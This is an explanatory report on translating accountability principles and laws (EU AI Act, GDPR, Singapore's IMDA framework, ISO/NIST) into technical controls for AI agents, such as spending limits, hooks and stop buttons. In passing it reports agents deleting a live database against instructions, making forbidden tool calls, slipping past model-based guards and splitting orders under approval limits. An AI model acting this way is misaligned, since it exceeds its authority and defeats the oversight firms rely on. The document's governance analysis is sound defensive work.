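# Turning accountability principles into technical controls for autonomous AI agents

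## Agents, accountability and technical controls

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it plan, use software tools and act over many steps with little human input. Companies use agents to write code, file expense claims and buy supplies. Accountability means that a person must explain and justify conduct to someone else, who can judge it and impose consequences. Laws, standards and company policies now often require a named human to answer for what an automated system decides. Engineers have to turn that requirement into technical controls such as permissions, logs and stop buttons, but these controls can work as designed and still leave nobody answerable.

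### How an agent works

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes the basic cycle in which the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input.

The model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request such as "search this supplier's catalogue for 27-inch monitors". The harness, meaning the ordinary software around the model, reads the request, carries it out and returns the result as more text for the model to work from. (Anthropic also counts the model's written instructions as part of the harness. It is clearer to keep the word for the software, because text and software constrain a model in very different ways.)

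A model retains nothing between sessions by itself, so the harness provides memory by saving notes and files and giving the model the relevant ones in later sessions. The harness also manages credentials, which are the passwords, access keys and payment details that let a tool act in the company's name. An agent needs credentials to make a purchase rather than only recommend one.

Suppose an engineering firm runs a purchasing agent, and an employee asks it for 40 monitors for a new office. The harness gives the model the request, the firm's purchasing policy and a list of available tools. The model calls the catalogue search, and the harness runs it and returns prices from several suppliers. The model compares them, reads a stored note that one supplier delivered late last spring, and calls the ordering tool with a supplier, a quantity and a price. The harness submits the order through the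 firm's account. If the supplier replies that the monitors are out of stock, the model reads the reply and starts again with another supplier, still without anyone at the firm having looked at anything since the original request.

Every one of those actions passed through the harness, so the firm can refuse, delay or record an action there. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent design, reports that production harnesses already cap the number of steps, the cost of each step and the running time, because an unchecked loop can cycle indefinitely and run up bills. Engineers can therefore control much of an agent's conduct with ordinary methods, even where those methods don't work on the model's inner workings.

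### Accountability as a relation

Much of the writing on accountability in AI goes back to Mark Bovens's 2007 article about the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. Bovens complained that the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed defining it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a superior, a court, an auditor, a parliament or a professional body.

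In account-giving, the actor first tells the forum what happened, the forum then questions the actor, and finally the forum passes judgment. Scholars disagree about whether sanctions belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never imposed, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences", though, because an ombudsman with no power to punish can still be very effective at getting a wrong put right.

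Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi turn the relation into a checklist of questions in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*. Most of the questions are easy to ask about the purchasing agent if, for example, it orders 400 monitors when the employee asked for 40.

- Who answers? The head of procurement, if the firm has given her that role.
- To whom? The finance director in the first place, and perhaps an external auditor later.
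- For what? The orders the agent places, and the way the firm set it up to place them.
- By what standard? The purchasing policy and the department's budget.
- With what consequence? She may have to reverse the order, explain the loss, or give up the authority to run the agent at all.

If any of these lacks an answer, the relation is incomplete, however good the software is.

The phrase "accountable agent" can mislead. It usually means a person or an institution, because in political science an "agent" is whoever acts on behalf of a principal. Some researchers want software to fill that role. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, imagine earthquake-relief robots that explain a late delivery to a human operator, who questions them and then changes their rules. This would be valuable and covers the informing and debating stages quite well, but the consequences stage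 is harder to apply to software. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, reports Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders's view that people can sanction an AI system by modifying or deleting it. Deleting the purchasing agent might prevent the next mistake, but it would not pay for 360 surplus monitors or explain why the firm let the agent order them. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, uses a definition close to Bovens's and concludes that in too many cases people can neither question today's AI nor sanction it. For now, a person or an organisation has to be the one who answers, with the software as a source of evidence.

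### What accountability is not

Several neighbouring ideas get mistaken for accountability, and each of them is easier to build.

Causal responsibility is about what brought an event about. Cranefield and Oren repeat an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick: a bus passenger who leaves an empty seat between two strangers may be a cause of their marriage, yet nobody will call the passenger to account for it. The gap runs the other way too. A person can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine did, as Lechterman notes in discussing the work of the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. The head of procurement did not choose the number 400, and she may still have to answer for it. (Whether that is fair to her depends on what she could have known and done, which is a separate problem.)

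Legal liability imposes penalties or payments for conduct under legal rules. A firm can be liable to a supplier for an order and pay the bill without anyone explaining how the order came about. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) call liability without accountability "punishment without proof" in *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies of accountability for language-model applications.

Traceability means that someone could reconstruct what happened, usually from logs, which provides material for an account. Bovens argues that open government records help a forum do its work, but publishing them does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine them. Similarly, a complete log of the monitor order brings the firm no closer to accountability if no one has a duty to read it.

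The distinction between accountability and control matters most for engineers. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control, which works by making someone explain their conduct afterwards. Control also includes orders, budgets and laws that steer conduct beforehand, and he doesn't count these as accountability. Some political scientists instead define accountability as control, so that an official is accountable to whoever can direct him. Under Bovens's definition, a permission setting that blocks an order is control but not accountability, because it steers conduct without making anyone explain it. Such a setting can only supply something that accountability needs.

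### Five demands

What accountability needs, when software does the acting, comes down to five demands.

1. A named person. Managers often use a RACI matrix, a chart of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each activity. Many people may share the work, but the chart allows only one accountable person, the one with whom the buck stops. Without a name the forum runs into what Bovens calls the problem of many hands: so many people touched a decision that outsiders cannot tell whom to question. For the purchasing agent these would include the model's developer, the engineer who connected the ordering tool, and whoever wrote the purchasing policy.

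2. The authority and the means to intervene. Authority is the organisation's permission to stop the agent or overrule it, and the means is a mechanism that actually does so. They come apart easily. The head of procurement may have every right to cancel an order and no access to the system that placed it, or she may have a stop button and a boss who will not let her press it in the busy season.

3. Enough understanding to use them. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish ceremonial review, a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer examines evidence and reasoning. They find repeated warnings that review turns ceremonial when reviewers have too much to check or when the output reads fluently. Disclosure alone does not cure this. When the website Reddit released the code that showed how its content-moderation algorithm worked, Lechterman reports, prominent computer scientists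 could not agree on how to interpret it.

4. A record. For the monitor order this would cover the original request, the version of the model, the text the model received, each tool call and its result, and any approval. The version matters because suppliers update models and firms edit instructions, so the system that an investigator examines in June may not be the one that placed the order in May. Better records also shrink the problem of many hands, part of which exists only because nobody wrote down who did what.

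5. Consequences, with redress for those affected. Cranefield and Oren take over a list of remedies from research on public services: correcting the error, sanctioning those responsible, compensating for the harm, and changing procedures so that it does not happen again. Only one of these is punishment. The people harmed may also stand outside the chain of command, like a supplier whose bid the agent wrongly rejected. Lechterman gives a large-scale case, the World Bank, which two political scientists found highly accountable to the governments that authorise it and highly unaccountable to the people its decisions affect.

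The requirements for authority and understanding go beyond Bovens's definition. A forum could question and punish an official who had no power over what happened and did not understand it, and Bovens's conditions would still be met. Both requirements belong on the list because someone who could neither see nor change what happened can explain very little about it, and punishing that person will not improve the next order.

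Chaturvedi and colleagues divide the subject somewhat differently, into disclosure, oversight, organisational roles, professional duty, and enforcement with redress. Their count of the literature shows that studies discuss disclosure and oversight most, and enforcement and redress least. In practice, they write, deployments routinely lack a named accountable actor, a traceable record and a defined route to correction, which are three of the five demands.

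### Instruction and enforcement

A technical control is a software or hardware mechanism meant to carry out some part of a governance requirement. Controls differ greatly in how much they depend on the model's behavior. An instruction works only if the model follows it, while enforcement works whatever the model does, because something outside the model applies it.

The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gives examples of both instruction and enforcement. A developer can write an instruction such as "Never push directly to main" in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of every session. ("Main" is the official copy of a project's code.) Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes such files as "context, not enforced configuration". For enforcement, the same page directs developers to a hook, a small program that the harness runs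 before a tool call and that can block the call whatever the model decides.

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls relying on instructions "Pretty Please" enforcement, and blames it for an incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database after being clearly told to change nothing. Two experiments measured how often instructions fail. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 in episodes designed to draw out forbidden tool calls. Without the policy in its instructions, the model made forbidden calls in more than 98% of episodes. With the policy, it did so in 14.8% of episodes on one set of tests and 13.2% on another. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) found a weaker effect. Instructions cut violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%, and the rate for individual models ranged from 25% to 85%. The effect was probably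 weaker because following the policy in this study depended on facts about the organisation that the model could not see. For example, a purchasing agent cannot obey a ban on suppliers in legal dispute with the firm if nothing it reads mentions the dispute.

Instructions help a lot, and leaving them out is a mistake, but they do not guarantee that an agent will comply. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains that a prompt, the text that the model receives, makes forbidden actions less likely but cannot stop one that the model proposes anyway. By contrast, the enforcement system in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) sits outside the agent and either runs an action or withholds it. If an attacker tricks the model into attempting a prohibited order, the system refuses it.

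Moving a check outside the agent does not make it reliable if the check is itself a language model. When *AgentPolicyForge* used other general-purpose models as external guards, violating calls still got through in roughly 10% to 17% of cases, about as often as when Claude Sonnet 5 policed itself. Some rules also cannot be enforced exactly. Baracaldo separates strict policies, which software can check exactly, from fuzzy ones, such as a ban on flattery, for which a probabilistic method is the best available. "Never order from a supplier on this list" is strict, but a hook cannot determine with certainty whether an agent has followed a fuzzy rule such as "Get good value."

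### Clean and strained translation

A firm can reliably enforce the wrong control. The translation from principle to control is clean if satisfying the control also satisfies the part of the principle it stands for, and strained if the control can be satisfied when the principle is not. Requiring a person to click "approve" before each order is a strained translation, because the person can click without reading.

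A spending limit is one of the easiest principles to turn into a technical control. Suppose the agent may not commit more than £5,000 of the firm's money in a month without a person's agreement. The control is a counter in the ordering tool that adds up the month's orders and refuses any that would take the total past £5,000. The tool checks each order before the money moves, and it applies the same limit as the policy, so an agent that stays within it has done what that part of the principle requires. The limit still holds if the model makes a mistake or is under attack.

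Even so, small changes in design can weaken the limit. If the tool checks each order separately, the agent can place three orders of £4,900 without ever exceeding it. The agent may not be trying to evade the limit, since three departments could have asked for equipment in the same week. A limit on total spending depends on earlier orders, and *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out that software can enforce rules that depend on earlier events only while the agent is running. The total also has to include every way the agent can spend money. If the agent can open a web browser and has the company card number in its memory, a limit inside the ordering tool protects very little, and the firm would do better to have the bank put the limit on the card.

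The counter is also narrow in scope. It limits how much the agent can spend without a person's agreement, but does not establish who chose the £5,000 limit, who would notice if the agent spent £4,900 on the wrong monitors, or who would have to explain that purchase to the finance director.

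## What laws and governance frameworks require

The engineering firm's own policy set the £5,000 limit in the ordering tool. Other requirements come from EU laws on AI and personal data, a Singapore government framework, and voluntary standards that a customer may insist on. These broadly hold people accountable for automated systems, but they differ in whom they bind and how specifically they describe what engineers should build.

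### Whom the texts bind, and from when

The most relevant articles of the EU's AI Act are Article 12 on logs, Article 14 on human oversight and Article 26 on the duties of deployers, the organisations that use a system. All three apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and safety components of products such as medical devices, which other EU laws already regulate (Annex I).

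An agent that orders monitors is on neither list. If the same firm sets up a second agent to rank job applicants, that one is high-risk. Calling it a chatbot would not change its classification, which depends on what a system is for and how the firm deploys it, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out. Adding a recruiter who signs off the rankings would not change it either. The law firm Arthur Cox reads the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, to mean that human oversight is something a high-risk system must have and does not affect whether the system is high-risk.

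The duties for most of these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The regulation mentions agentic AI by name only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, under "other emerging AI technologies".

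The regulation also has a generous exception for older systems. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a recruitment agent before the starting date, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new duties, and its customers are exempt from theirs too. The exception ends when the design changes significantly, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Much will depend on whether replacing the language model in an otherwise unchanged agent counts as a significant change.

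Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts automated decisions about people whether or not the system is high-risk. The GDPR has applied since 2018, so Article 22 can already cover the recruitment agent. It would rarely cover the purchasing agent because most suppliers are companies, though a sole trader whose bid the agent rejects might have a claim.

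The remaining texts are voluntary. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and issued version 1.5 in May. According to a summary by Conventus Law, firms don't have to follow it but remain legally accountable for what their agents do. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and outside auditors can certify that a firm meets it. There is no certification for the AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency. A customer can make either of these last two binding by writing it into a contract.

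### Overseers and owners

Under Article 26, a deployer must assign oversight of a high-risk system to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. IAPP reports that teams asked to prove they comply tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether anyone on it knows how the recruitment agent works or has the authority to switch it off.

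A firm that follows the article to the letter may still lack an accountable owner. The article requires overseers, in the plural, and a person who oversees a system is not necessarily the person who must answer for it. The firm could assign three well-trained recruiters to the agent without deciding which manager must explain a bad month of rankings to the board. The Act comes closer to requiring an accountable owner on the supplier's side. Article 17 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name, to have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a draft European standard on quality management addresses this requirement. A firm that builds its own recruitment agent is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties.

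IMDA devotes one of its framework's four parts to making humans "meaningfully accountable". It recommends dividing duties among four groups:

- senior leaders, who set the goals and permitted uses
- product teams, who design, test and monitor the agent
- cybersecurity teams
- users, who must follow the usage policies and report faults

It also recommends contracts that set out the obligations of the firm and its suppliers. This division of labour could leave four groups blaming one another. One of IMDA's case studies assigns accountability more precisely. At PwC Singapore, which uses agents to draft internal reports, a "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use and for ensuring human oversight, while other teams build the system and check its output.

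Elsewhere, IMDA is surprisingly lax about ownership. It recommends that each agent have a unique identity tied, for accountability, to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. Naming a department doesn't identify which person is responsible, and naming a supervising agent leaves open who is accountable for that agent.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to assign and communicate responsibilities and authorities for the relevant roles. NIST's framework includes a similar item on documented roles and a more specific one under which executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. Neither covers individual agents or classes of their actions, so an executive can accept responsibility for a whole AI programme without knowing that it includes a purchasing agent.

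### When human involvement counts

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

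The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, which is to add a person at the end of the process who approves every decision. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data protection regulators, tried to close it in its 2018 guidelines by stating that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

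Courts have applied much the same test. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic, noting among other things that Uber had not made the reviewers' qualifications clear. A lower court had accepted Uber's account two years earlier, so the same facts could count as human involvement or not, depending on how much proof the judges required.

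In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA only calculated a score, and a bank then refused the loan. The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision because the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, the recruitment agent's ranking may count as an automated decision even if a recruiter sends every letter. The judgment sets no threshold for "strongly", so a firm cannot be sure of avoiding this result by setting a quota, such as requiring recruiters to overturn one ranking in twenty.

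The United Kingdom has since put a version of this test into statute. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a package that lawmakers were still negotiating when the AI Act amendments took effect.

Article 14 of the AI Act approaches the matter from the design side. The provider must supply a high-risk system in such a way that the overseers can do five things:

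1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. intervene in its operation or stop it

The list covers what people are able to do, so a provider would meet its duty even if a recruiter had all five abilities and used none of them. The GDPR cases depend on what the reviewer actually did, which is harder to build into a product but closer to what accountability requires.

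The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this rule for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

IMDA gives the most guidance on when an agent should wait for a person. It recommends checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible actions and when the agent behaves unusually, and it suggests letting users add their own, such as approval for purchases above a set amount. Its examples of irreversible actions include sending communications and making payments. Read literally, this recommendation would stop the purchasing agent before every order, and IMDA itself warns that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale.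 Elsewhere it gives the example of a payment above a predefined amount, which is more workable, but the firm has to choose the amount.

The framework gives the example of Dayos, which sells business automation software. Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether human review was realistic. Its agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

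### Records and consequences

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for" automatic logging throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks, detecting substantial changes and monitoring the system in use. The Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, as aai-institute notes in its guide to record-keeping. The recruitment agent's provider would therefore have to decide whether to log the full text that the model received or only the final ranking.

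Remote biometric identification is again the exception. Its logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. Nothing else in Article 12 requires a log to identify a person, so the recruitment agent's log could satisfy the article without showing which recruiter approved its actions.

Deployers must retain logs that are under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for a rejected applicant who learns about the agent late. The phrase "under their control" could also matter, since when a firm rents an agent, the supplier may hold most of the logs.

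Technical standards will supply some of the missing detail. CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies, circulated a draft on logging in May 2026 as the first part of their *AI trustworthiness framework*. An international standard on the same subject was further along, but *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) noted in June that neither was final.

IMDA recommends logging each step of an agent's work, recording whether the agent acted independently or on behalf of a particular user, and making sure that nobody can delete the records of a failure. ISO/IEC 42001 includes a control on event logs, which should run at least while the system is in use. A firm can leave out this control if it justifies the omission in its statement of applicability.

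The consequences in EU law fall mainly on organisations. Providers and deployers that breach their duties under the AI Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and a breach of Article 22 of the GDPR can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4%. Neither fine requires the firm to determine which of its managers was at fault.

Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people affected by a significant decision to an explanation of the part that a high-risk Annex III system played in it. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitles a person to know the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. This duty could be hard to meet for an agent built on a language model, because there may be no formula and the model's own explanation of a decision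 may not be accurate.

### The five demands compared

The table compares each text with the five demands of accountability. "Partly" means that a firm could follow the text and still not meet the demand.

| Text | Binding? | Named person | Authority and means to intervene | Understanding | Record | Consequences and redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 26 | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Partly: overseers, but no single owner | Yes: authority from the deployer, means from the provider | Yes | Partly: logs, mostly without fixed contents | Yes, through other articles: fines and a right to an explanation |
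| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, already, for significant decisions about people | No: the organisation answers | Yes: a reviewer who can change the decision | Yes, as regulators interpret it | No, though other articles require some records | Yes: a right to contest, with fines and compensation under other articles |
| IMDA's framework | No | Partly: roles, and an identity that may lead only to a department | Yes: approval checkpoints and ways to take agents offline | Yes: training and audits of reviewers | Yes | Partly: a human contact point, no penalty |
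| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, unless a contract requires it | Partly: roles across the organisation | Partly: guidance on reviewers who can override | Partly: staff competence | Partly: event logs, which a firm may justify omitting | Partly: corrective action, possible loss of certificate |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No | Partly: executives and documented roles | Yes: mechanisms to override or deactivate | Partly: training | Partly: documentation and monitoring | Partly: ways to appeal, no penalty |

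No text in the table fully requires a named person, although that is the easiest of the five demands to meet. The more detailed texts also tend to have less legal force. IMDA gives engineers the most usable advice, including a preference for enforcement over instructions and a rule that actions should fail by default when no approver is reachable, but this advice is not binding. Breaches of the AI Act can lead to large fines, but the Act leaves most of these design choices to firms.

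NIST may provide more detail for agents. In February 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research on their security and identity (the subject of a separate NIST paper). The initiative imposes no duties on firms that use agents.

### The stop button as a hard case

The fifth ability in Article 14 is the best evidence that the texts sometimes name a mechanism as well as a duty. Overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and the system must come to a halt in a safe state. NIST's framework specifies only the function, which is to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that performs badly.

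The wording is looser than it first appears. All five abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that a low-stakes system needs less. "A similar procedure" could cover many designs. Suppose the recruitment agent is sending 300 rejection emails when a recruiter notices that it has misread the job description. The provider might have given her any of these:

- a chat box in which she can tell the agent to stop
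- a switch in the harness that refuses all further tool calls
- a way to cancel the agent's email credentials

Typing "stop" into the chat box only gives the model an instruction, which it may not follow. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", which counts against relying on the chat box alone, and a regulator would probably agree. But the article doesn't expressly require a stop mechanism that works whether or not the model follows the instruction. It also doesn't set a time limit for stopping or address other agents that the first one has started.

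"A safe state" is harder still to define. If the switch stops the agent after 120 emails, 120 people have received wrong rejections and 180 have heard nothing. Whether that state is safe depends on whether someone can tell the two groups apart and write to the first. Engineers can often define a safe state for industrial machinery in advance, such as a blade at rest, but for an agent halfway through a task somebody has to define it case by case, and the Act does not specify who.

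Guidance may narrow the choices. The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include the oversight article. A draft European standard on human oversight was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN. DIN says the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. If the Commission adopts it as a harmonised standard, providers that follow it will be legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers, but they could still choose another method and prove that it works.

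The AI Act leaves only some mechanisms open. It requires two-person checks and minimum log contents for biometric identification, and six months of storage for logs. It also requires that a person be able to bring an agent to a halt in a safe state, but it doesn't specify how to engineer this.

The Act also divides responsibility for stopping a system between the provider and the deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to supply the means to stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must appoint someone with the authority to use those means, and must suspend the system when it has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. If the recruiter has a working stop button but needs her director's permission to press it, the remaining 180 emails go out while she waits. In that case the provider has met its duty, but the firm is probably in breach of its own.

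## How a principle becomes a rule that software can enforce

The AI Act requires a way to halt a high-risk agent, and IMDA recommends human approval for large payments. Engineers still have to work out what the harness should check before it runs a tool call. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) offers a five-step method for this and applies it to a purchasing agent much like the engineering firm's. It is a position paper that doesn't test the method empirically, so there is no evidence yet that the method gives firms better controls.

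Koch starts by separating four things that people often run together:

- a governance objective, which is a goal such as accountability or limited access
- a technical control, such as an approval gate or a restricted set of credentials
- a runtime guardrail, which is a technical control that allows, blocks, delays or changes an action while the agent is working
- assurance evidence, such as logs and audit reports, which shows what the controls did

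A firm that confuses them can satisfy a governance framework while its agent runs without any meaningful check.

### Koch's five steps

The first step is to extract the objective from a standard or company policy. One of Koch's examples is a rule that purchases above €5,000 require human approval, though the figure is illustrative and no standard sets it. The rule applies to each purchase, unlike the firm's monthly limit, which capped total spending. Its objective is presumably to have a person consider any large commitment of the firm's money before the firm makes it.

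In the second step, the firm rewrites the objective as a tuple, which is a fixed list of parts:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

Koch fills in a tuple for a different rule, about approved suppliers. For the €5,000 rule it would look like this, using the evidence that Koch suggests:

| Part | Meaning | Entry for the €5,000 rule |
|---|---|---|
| a | who acts | the purchasing agent, on behalf of the employee who made the request |
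| x | type of action | submitting a purchase order |
| r | what the action affects | the firm's money |
| φ | condition | the order comes to more than €5,000 and has no valid approval |
| δ | decision | escalate: hold the order until a person approves or refuses it |
| ε | evidence | an approval token, the requester's identity, the time, and an entry in a log that nobody can alter |
| o | accountable owner | the head of procurement |

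To fill in the table, somebody has to decide whether the €5,000 includes tax and delivery, and whether the employee who asked for the goods may also approve the purchase. The original sentence left both questions open, and an engineer who went straight to writing code would have settled them without anyone noticing.

The third step is to judge how well software could enforce the requirement while the agent is running. Koch gives six criteria. The table applies them to two requirements from the same case study. Koch rates the €5,000 rule high, but gives a low rating to the requirement that supplier ranking "should remain fair, explainable, and contestable".

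| Criterion | Approval above €5,000 | Fair and contestable ranking |
|---|---|---|
| When the harm has to be prevented | Before the order goes out | Unfairness often shows only across many rankings |
| Whether software can see what it needs beforehand | Yes, the order contains the price | No, a ranking doesn't show what a fair one would have been |
| How precise the rule is | One number | No agreed formula |
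| How much judgment it needs | Little | A great deal |
| How easily the firm can undo a mistake | Cancelling may be expensive | The firm can often redo a ranking before it signs a contract |
| How clear the evidence is | A token and a log entry | A log shows the ranking, but not whether it was fair |

Koch calls the criteria heuristic and gives them no weights. A firm shouldn't average them, because a single failure can rule out a runtime check. If the ordering tool had no access to the price, the €5,000 rule would be just as precise, but the tool could not enforce it.

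The fourth step assigns the requirement to one or more layers. The governance layer holds the goal, the thresholds and the exceptions. The design-time layer determines which tools and credentials the agent gets, and the runtime layer checks individual actions. The assurance layer covers audits and reviews. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person by default. *SARC* (2026), another framework for governing agents, sorts constraints similarly. It checks hard constraints before an action and soft ones after it, and escalates the rest.

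Koch puts the €5,000 rule mainly in the runtime layer, but runtime checks also depend on design choices. For example, the case study's rule that orders must go to approved suppliers is far easier to enforce when the agent has only procurement tools and limited credentials.

The last step is to name the evidence and the accountable owner for every control. The tuple already has a field for each, but keeping ownership records accurate is a separate problem.

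### Why fair ranking resists translation

In the case study, Koch handles fair ranking through the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions, and does not try to turn it into a runtime rule.

A firm could enforce more of the requirement by splitting it up. "Contestable" might become a rule that the agent cannot close a tender until the harness has sent every losing bidder a contact address. Software can check that the harness sent the addresses. "Explainable" might become a form on which the agent must give its reasons for each ranking. Software can check that the agent filled in the form, but not that it gave its real reasons. "Fair" is the hardest to turn into a rule, because people who agree on every fact about a ranking can still disagree about whether it was fair.

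Replacing "fair" with something measurable can lose part of its meaning. Suppose the firm decides that no supplier may receive more than 40% of its orders. The rule is precise, software has all the data it needs to enforce it, and it would do well on most of Koch's criteria. But it would also allow the agent to divide all the work among three established suppliers and never consider a newcomer. The rule lacks what Koch calls policy fidelity, which is whether a control preserves the meaning of the original objective or has "narrowed a broad requirement into a misleading heuristic". The six criteria miss this problem because they measure how enforceable a rule is, not whether it is the right rule.

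This kind of narrowing can happen without anyone deciding on it. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), a study of how organisations put AI ethics into practice, describes how people treated building a forced-labour risk score as a technical matter. The choice of indicators and the method of combining them had ethical consequences that nobody explicitly discussed. A purchasing agent's ranking formula involves the same kinds of choices. If it gives price 70% of the weight, somebody has limited how much a supplier's treatment of its workers can matter, whether or not they thought of it that way.

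### Two orders of €3,000

The €5,000 rule doesn't fully capture the principle, because an agent can split a large purchase into smaller orders. Suppose the new office needs desks costing €6,000, and the agent orders half of them on Monday and half on Tuesday, for €3,000 each time. Neither order exceeds €5,000, so neither needs approval, and the firm spends €6,000 without anyone considering it.

As with the split orders under the monthly limit, the agent need not be trying to evade anything, but the rule itself can encourage splitting. An agent that has to wait on large orders may find that it can finish the task sooner with small ones. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* warns that constraints can push agents towards routes that nobody anticipated.

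*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem, in which every step passes its own check but the steps together break the policy. In the paper's example, a purchasing agent that may spend $100 at a time without approval and $250 a day in total makes three $90 purchases in one day, for a total of $270. A more accurate check on single purchases would not help, because each purchase is within the $100 limit.

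The obvious repair is a running total, like the one behind the monthly limit. Let U be the value of all orders placed without approval in the past 30 days, and v the value of the new order. The order goes ahead without approval only if

U + v ≤ €5,000

On Monday U is zero and v is €3,000, so the first order goes out. On Tuesday U is €3,000, so the second order brings the sum to €6,000 and needs a person's approval. U excludes approved orders because otherwise, after one approved order for €20,000, even a box of pens would need approval from the head of procurement for the rest of the month.

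This is better, but it doesn't fully restore the purpose of the rule. The first order has already gone out by the time anyone sees the second. Refusing the second would leave the office with only half its desks, so it is harder than refusing a single €6,000 order would have been. The approval request should at least show both orders.

The total also has to include payments still in progress. *APEX* (2026), a payment system for agents, checks a simple running total against a daily budget. If a total of this kind includes only completed payments, the software can check two orders that arrive together against a total of zero and approve both, even if together they exceed the budget. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol, therefore also counts money set aside for payments in progress. *TrustBound* (2026) describes a ledger that reserves part of the budget for each payment attempt in a single indivisible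 step, so that two attempts cannot claim the same money.

It is less clear whose spending belongs in the total. If each department's agent has its own counter, two departments can still commit €6,000 between them. A total for the whole firm prevents this, but it will also stop many small, unrelated orders. Limits per supplier can fail because one supplier may appear in the records under two names. Kurady and colleagues point out that keeping more records cannot fix a total that adds up the wrong things.

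### Rules about sequences

Earlier actions can matter even when there are no amounts to add up. Suppose the agent reads a confidential quotation from one supplier and later emails a rival supplier to negotiate. It needs permission to do both, and each is harmless alone. The firm wants to forbid the email once the agent has read the quotation, at least if the email could reveal it.

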